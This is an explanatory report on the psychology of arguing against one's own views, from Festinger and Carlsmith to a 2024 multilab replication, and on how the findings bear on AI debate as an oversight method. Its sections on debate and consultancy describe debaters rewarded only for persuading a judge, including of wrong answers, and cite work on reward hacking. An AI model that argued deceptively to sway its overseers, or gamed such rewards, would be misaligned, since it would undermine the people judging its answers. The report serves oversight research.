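# Belief change when people argue against their own views, and what it means for AI debate

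## Arguing a side one does not hold, and how AI debate asks for it

Counterattitudinal advocacy is arguing, in speech or writing, for a position one does not hold. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1950s and have usually found that people move somewhat closer to the position they argued for. AI debate, which AI safety researchers proposed in 2018 as a way to check AI systems that know more than their supervisors, can require something similar. Two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, so one of them may have to defend an answer it would not give if asked directly.

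### A student writes in favour of higher fees

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) put nearly 4,900 students in 19 countries through a version of a procedure that psychologists had used for decades. Most of the students firmly opposed higher tuition fees. At least a week before the main session, most participants had filled in a survey about student life, which asked how much they agreed that the university should raise its tuition fee for the coming academic year. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), the average answer was about 1.6.

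In the laboratory, the student then read that a university committee was considering a substantial fee increase, already had arguments against it, and now wanted only arguments in favour. The student had at most five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and immediately afterwards answered the same item about fees again.

Psychologists call this an induced-compliance experiment: it gets people to act against their views and then measures whether the views have moved. Experimenters often vary how free the student feels to refuse. Under high choice, they remind the student that the task is voluntary and ask for consent. Under low choice, they just tell the student to start. (A debater in most AI debates is nearer to low choice, since a prompt hands it a side and that is that.)

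Students' answers rose by an average of 1.00 point between the survey and the laboratory if they wrote in favour of the increase, and by 0.47 if they wrote about other matters for the committee. The estimated effect of arguing for the increase is the difference, 0.53 points, or about half of what the first group's change alone would suggest.

Raw points are also hard to compare across experiments, because researchers in this field have used attitude scales with anything from 5 to 61 steps. They therefore report a standardised effect, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

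$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

After the essay, the students who had argued for higher fees averaged 2.60 on a 9-point scale and the comparison group averaged 2.14, a difference of 0.46 points. The standard deviations, which measure how widely answers scatter around the average, were 1.91 and 1.61, or about 1.79 when pooled. Dividing the difference by the pooled figure gives an effect size (d) of about 0.26. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the essay group would score above a randomly chosen student from the comparison group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the essay had no effect. The 57 is only a rough guide because the real answers bunch at the bottom of the scale. Vaidis and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.43 for the typical effect in social psychology. The essay writers moved towards the position, but their average still showed clear opposition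 to it.

### Beliefs and attitudes

The tuition item measures an attitude, meaning how strongly someone supports or opposes something. A belief is something a person takes to be true. People hold beliefs with more or less confidence, so researchers often ask for a probability. A student can oppose higher fees while believing they would pay for better teaching.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, measured both beliefs and attitudes at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. One motion expressed regret at the EU's introduction of free movement. To measure beliefs, the researchers asked debaters how probable it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of travel without border checks. They paid for accuracy to give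 debaters a reason to report what they really thought. To measure attitudes, they had debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement. Beliefs about facts shifted clearly towards the assigned side, but there was only weak evidence that the charity choices did.

A prior belief is what a person or a model believed, or said it believed, before the task. Researchers must judge a language model's beliefs mostly by what it says, and a single reply is poor evidence because the same model can answer differently when the wording changes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore put 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion to four models, five times each, and took the most frequent answer as the model's position. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed sides, which left 145.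 Many of these answers are attitudes by the definition above, but the debate literature calls them beliefs. A stable answer is a minimal definition of belief, but researchers can check it before and after a task.

### How an AI debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for questions whose answers a person cannot check unaided. Their example is choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The human judge may know nothing about passport offices but learns another relevant fact from each exchange, and each debater has a strong incentive to raise what the other left out.

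"AI safety via debate" proposes debate mainly as a training method. A system debates copies of itself many times, and the winner of each debate is rewarded. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The hope that this will make its answers honest rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Most experiments so far run debates without training anyone on the outcome. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Most of the debaters were people standing in for future AI systems, but GPT-4 debated in some sessions.

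1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and writes down how probable each seems.
2. A random draw gives each debater one of the answers to defend.
3. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing the other's.
4. The judge comments, asks questions and revises the probabilities, and the debaters take turns to argue and to quote short passages from the story.
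5. The judge decides when to stop, and the probabilities at that point are the verdict.

The judge, here and in what follows, is the human or weaker model that reads the arguments and picks an answer. Michael and colleagues scored judges and debaters by different rules, and the difference explains a good deal about the debater's position. If the judge ends with probability p on the correct answer after choosing t times to continue, the judge's score is

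$$S_{\text{judge}} = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

whereas a debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to that debater's own answer, right or wrong. Suppose the judge continues twice and stops at 80% for the correct answer. The judge scores about −0.42, the debater with the correct answer −0.32 and the opponent −2.32 (closer to zero is better). The truth enters only the judge's formula. A debater earns points for persuasion and nothing else, which is deliberate, because the method is supposed to work without anybody having to trust the debaters.

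### Consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues unopposed for one answer. The judge can question the consultant but has no second expert to point out what the consultant has left out. In Michael and colleagues' version, the consultant argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge gets the same amount of argument per round as in a debate.

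They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, the training rewards plausibility. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. The parallel is only partial, because a consultant is randomly assigned the wrong answer half the time and an everyday chatbot is not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this random assignment probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate.

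### When a debater argues against its own answer

Carro and colleagues object that experimenters had treated "lying" as defending whatever the answer key marks as wrong. A debater defending the wrong answer may sincerely believe it, in which case it is not arguing against its prior belief. Its opponent, defending the correct answer, may be the one doing so. Counterattitudinal advocacy means arguing for a side that conflicts with one's prior belief, whether or not that side is correct.

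In a common AI debate set-up, two copies of the same model must defend opposite answers to a question. If the model has a settled answer, one copy always argues against it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, used this set-up, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. The researchers expected that models trained to be truthful might drift towards a shared position and merely phrase it differently, so they instructed each debater to keep to a line of reasoning consistent with its side.

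Other debate designs require less arguing against one's own view. In Irving and colleagues' original game, each agent states its own answer, and the two answers may be the same. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested an "open" debate in which one debater defends the answer the model would give if asked directly, so that debater in effect chooses its side. The opponent is still assigned the other answer, and if it is a copy of the same model, it argues against the answer it would have given.

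More recent work on training does not assign each debater an answer to defend. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had one player solve a mathematics problem and a second player, the critic, criticise the solution before a weaker AI judge. They tried two instructions for the critic. The first was to confirm correct solutions and attack only real flaws, and the second was to present the strongest evidence against the solution regardless of its merits. Only the second openly asks a critic to attack work it may think correct. But under both, the critic's reward is 1 − r, where r is the share of the judge's votes in favour of the solution, so a critic that honestly confirms a good solution lowers its own reward.

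Consultancy also has a milder form. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a comparison in which the consultant faces no critic and is not told to argue falsely. "AI debate" and "consultancy" therefore each cover arrangements that differ in whether a model is told to argue a side it does not hold, and a result from one arrangement cannot be assumed to hold for another.

### Arguer, evaluator and judge

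An argument can change the mind of the person making it, someone who thinks it over, or someone who has to judge it. Findings about one of these roles are weak evidence about the others.

To find out whether building a case for a side changes the arguer's belief, researchers assign sides at random and then compare the two groups' beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues made this comparison just before the debates began. Because the assignment is random, a shift towards the assigned side is unrelated to which side is right. If one side is right, people who shift this way move towards the wrong answer about half the time.

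An evaluator weighs the case against their own view without having to argue for it. Schwardmann and colleagues cite experiments with mixed results. In some, prompts to focus on the opposing side led to more balanced argument, but in others, exposure to opposing views hardened the views people already had.

The judge hears the arguments and must choose an answer. Debate helps oversight only if it moves the judge towards the correct answer, so testing it requires questions with known answers. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. Consultancy produced no gain, and results with weaker AI judges were mixed. These findings are encouraging for debate with human judges, but they leave open how arguing affected the debaters, because researchers can score the judge without asking what the debaters believe.

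### Proposed explanations for the arguer's shift

Self-persuasion is a shift in one's own belief that comes from building a case for a side, whatever the mechanism. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and much of the experimental work is an attempt to tell them apart.

The oldest account here is that a student who writes in favour of higher fees while opposing them experiences cognitive dissonance, the discomfort said to arise when a person's beliefs and actions conflict. The student can't undo the writing, so they relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. In the self-perception account, the student infers their attitude from their behaviour, much as an onlooker would, without any need for discomfort. Having written three paragraphs for higher fees, they conclude that they can't be all that opposed.

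Biased argument search explains belief change by the reasons people find when they argue. They look mainly for points on one side, then judge the whole question by what they find, without allowing for the lopsided search. Schwardmann and colleagues found some support for this among their debaters, who had put more effort into arguments for their own side in the debate.

A language model's answers may also change through a context effect, in which text already in the conversation influences the answers but the model itself stays the same. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, found that GPT-4o's stated view of Vladimir Putin shifted in the direction of an essay it had just written about him. Cummins and colleagues, in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, replied that an essay's slant moves the model's ratings whoever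 wrote it, so the shift need not depend on the model being the author. Lehr and colleagues dispute this with new data in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025). If the text alone causes the shift, the shift should disappear in a new conversation.

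## The first experiments and the rival explanations of the shift

In 1954 the psychologists Janis and King asked people to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with, and compared them with people who only listened to it. The speakers moved further towards the view than the listeners. Two years later they added a group who read out a prepared speech and concentrated on delivering it well. The improvisers moved further than these readers too.

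So neither hearing the case nor saying it aloud accounts for the whole shift. Janis and King thought that improvisers rehearse the case in their heads, come up with new arguments for it and end up convincing themselves. That doesn't explain why arguments people come up with themselves should work better. People might remember these arguments better, trust them more because they are their own, or pick ones they personally find hard to resist.

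In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) called the evidence for this explanation "not altogether conclusive". They tested another theory, which made a prediction most people wouldn't expect.

### A dull hour and a paid lie

Festinger and Carlsmith used 71 male students from the introductory psychology course at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with twelve spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The tasks were meant to bore him, but the experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and took notes so that he would think his performance was being studied.

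The experimenter then gave a false explanation of the study. He said that some participants started the tasks knowing nothing about them, while others first met an assistant who posed as a previous participant and told them how enjoyable the tasks had been. Students in the control group heard this and went on to an interview. With the others, the experimenter became hesitant and a little embarrassed. He said the assistant couldn't come that day and the next participant was already waiting, and he asked the student to fill in and to be on call in case it happened again. He offered some students $1 for this and others $20.

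A student who agreed had two minutes with the next participant, an undergraduate secretly working for the experimenters. After he said something positive, she replied that a friend had found the experiment boring and advised her to get out of it. Most students assured her that it was very interesting.

Finally an interviewer asked about the tasks. The students believed that he was surveying experiments for the psychology department, which gave them little reason to keep up the pretence, and he did not know what anyone had earned. These were the average ratings on the two questions closest to the lie, both on a scale from −5 to +5:

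| Question | Control | $1 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Would you take part in a similar experiment? | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The students who lied for a dollar rated the tasks as mildly enjoyable. The students who lied for twenty rated them about as the control group did. Festinger and Carlsmith give a t-value of 2.22 for the difference between the two payments on the first question, and with n = 20 students in each group this converts to a standardised effect:

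$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.22 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{20}} \approx 0.70$$

That is much larger than the 0.26 for the tuition essays, but with so few students the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 1.34. On the second question, the averages follow the same pattern but the answers vary more, and the difference between the payment groups could easily be due to chance (t = 1.46).

The table covers sixty students. Festinger and Carlsmith excluded eleven others, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Five suspected the real purpose, three refused the job, and two told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they were there to say otherwise. One demanded her phone number so that he could explain everything later. Some of these students had resisted the lie, and they probably still thought the tasks were dull. If all eleven had given the control group's average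 rating, the gap between the two paid groups would still be about 1.00 point, down from 1.40.

### Why less money should change more minds

In 1953, Herbert Kelman found that a larger reward produced a smaller change in belief, the opposite of what he had predicted. But more of his participants complied when the reward was larger, so his groups differed in who had done the task as well as in the reward they were offered.

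Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, makes sense of the reversal. The student knows that the pegs were dull and that he told somebody they were fun, and these two pieces of knowledge clash. He also knows why he said it, and his reasons fit with having said it. If D stands for everything that clashes with the lie and C for everything that fits with it, the amount of dissonance depends on

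$$\frac{D}{D + C}$$

The theory has no units for D or C, but invented numbers show how the fraction behaves. Suppose D is 4 for every student, and C is 1 for a student paid one dollar and 12 for a student paid twenty. The fraction is then 0.80 for the student paid one dollar and 0.25 for the student paid twenty. The better-paid student has a good explanation for lying and can go on thinking that the pegs were dull. The other student has hardly any explanation and cannot take the lie back, but he can still change his mind about the pegs. The theory therefore predicts the most change at the smallest payment that gets a student to agree to lie, and less at any larger payment.

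Besides changing his mind about the pegs, he could also decide that the experiment mattered to science, which would make the lie easier to excuse. The $1 group did rate the experiment's scientific value higher than the $20 group did, but the difference was not convincing (t = 1.79). The groups barely differed on how much they said they had learned about their own abilities, a question Festinger and Carlsmith included because dissonance should not affect it.

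Janis and King's explanation could still account for the result if the students paid $1 had argued harder than those paid $20. Festinger and Carlsmith had taped the conversations to check this. Two raters who did not know how much each student was paid scored him on five scales, including the strength of his claims and how convincing he sounded. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every scale. This is decent evidence that the $1 students did not argue better aloud, but the tapes could not capture any reasons they thought up silently, during the conversation or on the way to the interview.

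### The freedom to refuse

In an experiment by Milton Rosenberg, larger payments produced more change rather than less, as one would expect if payment simply rewards the new opinion. Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude in attitude change*, suspected that Rosenberg's procedure had made it hard for people to say no.

Their first experiment varied the payment and the freedom to decline. Smaller payments produced more change when people felt free to decline, and larger payments produced more when they did not. In a second experiment, they followed Rosenberg's procedure closely and got his result, but the result reversed when they changed the procedure so that people had a real option to decline. The effect of payment depended on whether people could still back out after hearing how much they would get. If they had already committed,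 the payment worked as a reward.

This fits the Stanford experiment, where the students were told the pay before they agreed and three of them turned the job down. It also fits Festinger's fraction, because an order gives a person a good reason for having said something and so adds to C, just as money does.

Vaidis and colleagues report that researchers later moved from varying the payment to varying how much choice participants had, as in the high-choice and low-choice conditions of the tuition experiment. They also report that these experiments usually had only around 20 people per condition, and they include Linder, Cooper and Jones among their examples. Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment, the model for the 2024 replication that found no effect of choice, had only ten per condition.

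Calder, Ross and Insko (1973), in *Attitude change and attitude attribution*, added the condition that the lie must have unwelcome consequences. They had 108 women tell a waiting student that a dull task was interesting, and varied the payment, whether the women had a choice, and the consequences of the lie. Payment made no difference in either direction unless the consequences were unwelcome. When they were, less money led to more attitude change among women who had a choice, and more money led to more change among women who had none. Researchers can easily miss a pattern that depends on three conditions, which may explain some of the conflicting results. But they can also easily explain away a failed experiment by saying that it lacked one of the three.

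### Looking for reasons on one side

Janis did not accept the dissonance account. In 1965, he and his colleague Gilmore argued that people who agree to argue for a position become temporarily motivated to look for arguments that support it. Janis called this biased scanning, and it is the origin of what this report calls biased argument search. Biased scanning does not require any discomfort.

In Janis and Gilmore's experiment, students who believed they were writing essays for a public-spirited organisation changed their views more than those who believed the essays would serve a commercial interest. Dissonance theory predicts the opposite, because a disreputable sponsor gives people less reason to write and so leaves them with more to justify. The biased-search account explains the result by saying that people who distrust the sponsor make less effort to find arguments.

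If the account is right, people who improvise more should change more. *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change* describes an experiment that tested this with counterattitudinal speeches. Participants who had no choice about giving the speech tended strongly to improvise, but improvising was unrelated to how much their attitudes changed. Choice had no overall effect on attitudes either, which is hard for dissonance theory to explain. However, listeners rate improvisation, so it is a rough measure of the speaker's mental search for arguments. Schwardmann and colleagues came closer to measuring that search by asking their debaters how many arguments they saw for each side, and the answers supported a one-sided search.

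### Inferring an attitude from one's own behaviour

Daryl Bem proposed the self-perception account in 1967. An observer who sees a man praise a task for $20 learns nothing about the task, since most people would praise it for $20. If the man praises it for $1, the observer may well conclude that he liked it. Bem suggested that the man himself reasons the same way, at least when his own feelings are weak or unclear.

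To test his explanation, Bem described the Stanford experiment to outsiders and asked them to estimate how much a student in one of its conditions had enjoyed the tasks. They gave higher estimates for the student who had lied for $1 than for the one who had lied for $20. The outsiders hadn't lied, so they had no reason to feel uncomfortable. The pattern in the ratings can therefore arise without discomfort, though this doesn't show that the students felt none.

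The accounts make different predictions about a debater who is told which side to take. Dissonance theory predicts little change in belief, because the instruction explains the debater's behaviour. Self-perception theory also predicts little change, because anyone given the same instruction would have had to make the same case, so the speech is not evidence of what the speaker believes. Biased argument search predicts a shift, provided that the debater looks for arguments in earnest. Experiments with assigned sides can therefore help separate biased argument search from the other two explanations.

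Separating dissonance from self-perception is harder. In the early 1970s two teams, Snyder and Ebbesen and Ross and Shulman, thought they had found a case where the theories make opposite predictions. Both teams had students who favoured student control of the curriculum write essays against it, and drew some students' attention to their original opinion. On the usual reading of dissonance theory, a student who has the old opinion clearly in mind feels its clash with the essay more sharply and should change more. Self-perception theory holds that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour only when they have little else to go on, so such a student should change less.

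Snyder and Ebbesen's results favoured self-perception, and Ross and Shulman's favoured dissonance. The results may have differed because one study drew attention to the old opinion before the essay and the other did so after it. Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, thought the results hardly mattered, because either theory could yield either prediction.

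Dissonance theory predicts less change in someone who has just thought hard about an opinion, because that person may be more committed to it, and a committed person will look for some other way to reduce the discomfort. Self-perception theory predicts more change. Greenwald imagines a demonstrator with a placard in favour of abortion rights. If you learn that he is a priest who has long opposed abortion legislation, you will probably conclude that he holds his new view more strongly than the other marchers do. By the same logic, a student who remembers having opposed the essay's position may take the essay as a sign that their opinion has really changed.

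Greenwald attributes the problem to loose links between the theories' concepts and what experimenters do. When a dissonance experiment fails, defenders of dissonance theory can say that people relieved the discomfort in some way nobody measured. Bem's defenders can likewise say that his outsiders lacked the right cues when they fail to match the real participants. Greenwald recalls that in the early 1960s, experimenters who wanted to know whether a procedure should produce dissonance did best to ask one of the theory's leading spokesmen.

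### The pill study

He made an exception for bodily effects, since only dissonance theory requires people to feel something unpleasant. The social psychologists Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper had already used this difference in 1974, when they gave students an inert pill before the students wrote an essay against their own views. They told some students that the pill would make them feel tense, others that it would relax them, and others that it would have no side effects.

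Among students who expected no side effects from the pill, those who had a choice about the essay moved towards its position more than those who had none, which is the usual result. This difference disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense and grew among those who expected it to relax them. Zanna and Cooper interpreted this as a sign that writing the essay by choice makes people uneasy. If they can blame the pill for their unease, they have no reason to change their opinion. If they feel uneasy despite a pill that should have relaxed them, the essay must have bothered them a good deal.

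This early experiment is the hardest to explain with self-perception theory, because inferring an attitude from behaviour creates no tension that people could attribute to a pill. But Zanna and Cooper inferred the tension from the pattern of opinions rather than measuring it physically, and Vaidis and colleagues list this study, too, as having a small sample. They also cite a 1994 experiment by Elliot and Devine that linked dissonance to unpleasant arousal, which eased once people had changed their attitude. That result would support dissonance theory directly, but Vaidis and colleagues include the experiment among those with suspiciously large effects (d above 1.5).

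In *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977), Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper then suggested that both theories are right about different cases, with self-perception applying to behaviour that fits a person's attitude and dissonance to behaviour that conflicts with it. Someone who mildly favours higher fees and writes a strong essay for them might infer a stronger opinion without any discomfort, while a firm opponent who writes the same essay would feel discomfort. Ronis and Greenwald questioned this division, and the three replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory could explain the existing data alone. If they are right, dissonance is the theory that applies, at least for people, to the case that matters most for AI debate, in which a debater defends an answer it rejects.

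### What the discomfort is about

Dissonance theory itself also changed. Festinger originally defined dissonance as a clash between any two things a person knows, where one implies the opposite of the other. One of his examples was a person standing in the rain who can see no sign of getting wet.

In 1968 Elliot Aronson narrowed Festinger's definition of dissonance to clashes with a firm expectation, above all what people expect of themselves. In his version, the Stanford student is troubled mainly by having misled someone when he thinks of himself as honest, and much less by the mismatch between the pegs and his description of them. Unlike Festinger's definition, Aronson's implies that a person who expects to behave badly should feel less dissonance after lying.

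In 1984, Cooper and Fazio restated dissonance theory with more emphasis on results. They argued that people feel dissonance when they hold themselves responsible for an unwelcome result they could have foreseen. On this view, inconsistency alone is not enough and may not even be necessary. Their version draws heavily on experiments like that of Calder, Ross and Insko, where the payment made no difference unless the lie had bad consequences. It also explains why choice matters, because people rarely feel responsible for what they had to do.

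Claude Steele argued in 1988 that a counterattitudinal act threatens people's overall sense that they are good and capable, and that they can restore this sense in a way unrelated to the act. Steele and Liu had already reported in 1983 that giving people a chance to affirm an important personal value reduced or removed the usual attitude change. This result is hard to explain with Festinger's original theory, because writing about one's love of music, for example, does nothing to reconcile an essay for higher fees with a dislike of higher fees.

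Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, had already doubted that the newer versions were still the same theory, because the motive in them was so close to protecting one's self-esteem. Psychologists had described that motive in the 1940s. The newer versions also no longer covered the man in the rain, since he is not responsible for the weather. Greenwald and Ronis raised the possibility that Festinger had been right. Inconsistency alone might have a real but weak effect, and researchers might have missed it because their experiments also threatened people's self-esteem, which has a stronger effect. The lie in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, for example, both contradicted what people believed and threatened their self-esteem.

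### Building the theories into simulated people

In the usual experiment, dissonance, its revisions and self-perception predict much the same thing. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, tried to distinguish the theories by writing each one as a procedure a computer can run. They used Concordia, a software library in which a language model plays characters and another component, the game master, narrates what happens to them. The model was Gemma 2, a fairly small one from Google. They gave each character, or actor, a personality and childhood memories.

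The actors differed in the questions the model had to answer before it decided what the character would do next:

- The Festinger actor lists current attitudes and beliefs and looks for any inconsistency among them and its behaviour. If it finds an important one, the program records that the character feels discomfort, generates three ways to resolve it and stores the most plausible in memory.
- The Aronson actor does the same, but counts only inconsistencies that threaten the character's view of itself as moral or competent.
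- The Bem actor asks what kind of person it is, what kind of situation this is, and what a person like that would do in it.
- The Minimal actor skips all such questions and serves as the comparison.

The researchers put these actors through the peg task, with payments of $5 and $200 to allow for modern prices, and ran each condition 50 times. The average enjoyment ratings, next to those of the Stanford students, were:

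| | Small payment | Large payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Festinger actor | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson actor | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem actor | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Minimal actor | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

All three theory-driven actors enjoyed the task more after the small payment than after the large one, and the Minimal actor did not. The actors also chose between household products. In another experiment, they expected to have to eat a dead earthworm, then were offered the chance to measure it instead. Between 60% and 86% of the theory-driven actors still ate the worm, compared with 80% of people in the original study and none of the Minimal actors. Writing about a personal value beforehand reduced the shifts, as in Steele's work.

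In Matyas and colleagues' table, the Minimal actor rated the task 0.75 to 0.93 points higher after telling the next participant it was fun than it did in the control condition, a gap at least four times its standard error. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the actor showed no attitude change in any condition. The actor did not show the effect of payment. But a plain language model, with no theory of attitude change built in, apparently does drift towards what its character has just said.

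The theory-driven results took a lot of tuning. In early runs the actors were not bored by turning pegs, which they treated as meditation or an exercise in concentration, so the researchers wrote into their memories that the task was tedious. The actors were also glad to help a stressed experimenter whatever the pay, and the researchers had to tell them repeatedly that $5 was very little money and $200 a lot. Reflecting on personal values at first increased the attitude change it was supposed to reduce. Matyas and colleagues report all this openly and regard the tuning as part of the method, because it brings out assumptions that the original researchers never had to write down, such as that a student in 1959 would find turning pegs dull.

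The match with the human data cannot settle the dispute. The researchers adjusted each actor until it reproduced the known results, so the match does not test the theory behind the actor. All three actors reproduced the pattern, so it does not favour one theory over the others. The researchers claim only that each procedure is sufficient to produce the effect, not that people use it.

The procedures are also interpretations of the theories. Bem never said how people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, so the Bem actor's three questions come from a later theory of decision-making by James March and Johan Olsen. The Festinger actor is told that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it, which is much of what the theory was meant to explain. Gemma 2's training data may well have included accounts of the peg experiment, and the researchers asked the actors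 the 1959 questions almost word for word.

The simulation also cannot repeat what made the pill study informative. That study best separated dissonance from self-perception, but it depended on people having a feeling they could mistake for something else, whereas the Festinger actor's discomfort is a sentence in its prompt.

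## The 39-laboratory replication of 2024 and the dispute over it

Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment had thirty participants, all students who opposed a ban on alcohol at their university. Ten wrote an essay in favour of a ban after hearing that they were free to refuse. Another ten wrote in favour because the experimenter told them to. The last ten were free to refuse and wrote against the ban. All of them had given their opinion one to three weeks earlier, and they gave it again straight after the essay, on a 31-point scale. Those who had freely argued for the ban moved towards it more than the other two groups did.

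The effect was very large. Vaidis and colleagues convert it to d = 2.40 (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 3.37). If the changes followed a bell curve, a student who had freely argued for the ban would have moved further than a student from the other groups more than 95% of the time. Average effects are much smaller in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many induced-compliance experiments. Kenworthy and colleagues reported an average of 0.81 in 2011, and Kim and colleagues reported 0.51 in 2014.

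Vaidis and colleagues chose this experiment as their model anyway. The field has no single standard experiment to repeat, and Croyle and Cooper had taken two precautions that many others skipped. They measured attitudes beforehand, so they could tell whether the free writers had moved towards the ban or the students under orders had turned further against it. They also included a comparison group that did not argue against its own view.

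### What the laboratories changed

The 2024 study replaced the original topic, an alcohol ban, because some universities already ban alcohol. The researchers asked students about 15 possible policies and chose higher tuition fees, which students disliked fairly uniformly. Two laboratories used other topics: harder exams in Bergen and 6 a.m. classes in Tehran.

They also replaced the comparison essay, in which students argued for their own view, because arguing for what one already thinks can strengthen the opinion, which would widen the gap between the groups for the wrong reason. Students in the new comparison group instead suggested other matters for the university committee to look into, and were free to refuse. The experimenter inevitably knew who had a choice, but did not know which essay a student with a choice was about to write.

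Earlier researchers usually dropped students who refused to write the essay or included arguments for their own side, which can remove around 20% of a group. The students most opposed to the essay's position are the most likely to do this and the least likely to change their minds, so dropping them exaggerates the effect. Vaidis and colleagues instead kept these students in the main analysis and dropped them only in a second one.

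Reviewers approved the design and the main analyses before any data were collected. The researchers calculated that 1,760 students would give them a 95% chance of detecting all the effects they were looking for, even if the effects were as small as 0.20 for choice and 0.25 for the essay. The 39 laboratories recruited 4,898 students. The largest groups excluded were students who had guessed the study's purpose and those who did not plan to stay at the same university. The researchers also excluded one laboratory entirely because about half of its remaining students refused to write. That left 3,822 students, of whom 2,724 had answered the fees question both before and after.

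### Choice made no difference

| | For higher fees, high choice | For higher fees, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude before (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Attitude after (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Average change | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

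(The average changes come from the students who answered twice, so they do not exactly equal the difference between the rows above them.)

Reminding students that they could refuse made them feel freer, by about two points (d = 0.77), but it did not make them more favourable to higher fees. Those who wrote under orders ended up very slightly more favourable than those given a choice (d = −0.03, confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The upper limit of that interval is well below the 0.20 that the researchers had cautiously assumed, and further below the averages in the meta-analyses. The result was similar for changes in attitude from before to after writing (d = 0.017, with an upper limit of 0.11).

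What students wrote about did matter. For those who freely argued for higher fees, the effect was 0.26 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.34). Those who were told to argue for them ended 0.52 points above the neutral group, or about d = 0.28.

Arguing for higher fees can't explain the neutral group's rise of 0.47 points, since these students hadn't done so. But they had just read that a committee was considering an increase, and they were answering in a laboratory, whereas most had given their first answer online. Either of these might have raised their answers a little.

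The pattern held when Vaidis and colleagues dropped the students who disobeyed (d = 0.015 for choice and 0.31 for the essay) and when they averaged four questions about fees instead of using one. They found no significant variation between laboratories, but the result was fairly close to significance (p = 0.07), so they may have missed some real differences. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to look for cultural differences in the same data, based on the idea that people who define themselves by their relationships may respond differently to inconsistency.

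### Students felt conflicted, but the conflicted ones moved least

After giving their opinion, the students rated how they had felt while writing. Those who had argued for higher fees reported about 0.6 standard deviations more conflict than the neutral group, and slightly more discomfort (a little over 0.2). Choice made no difference here either. So writing against one's own view seems to be unpleasant, as dissonance theory claims.

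The theory also predicts that students who felt more conflicted would end up more favourable to higher fees, because the unpleasantness is supposed to change their minds. They ended up less favourable. Among those who had freely argued for the increase, attitudes were about 0.32 points lower for each extra point of conflict on the five-point scale, and 0.28 points lower for each extra point of discomfort. In the neutral group, feelings and attitudes were unrelated.

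Vaidis and colleagues also ran a mediation test. If writing the essay changes attitudes by causing conflict, the attitude gap between the essay writers and the neutral group should shrink once the statistical model accounts for conflict. Instead, the gap grew from 0.46 to 0.63 points.

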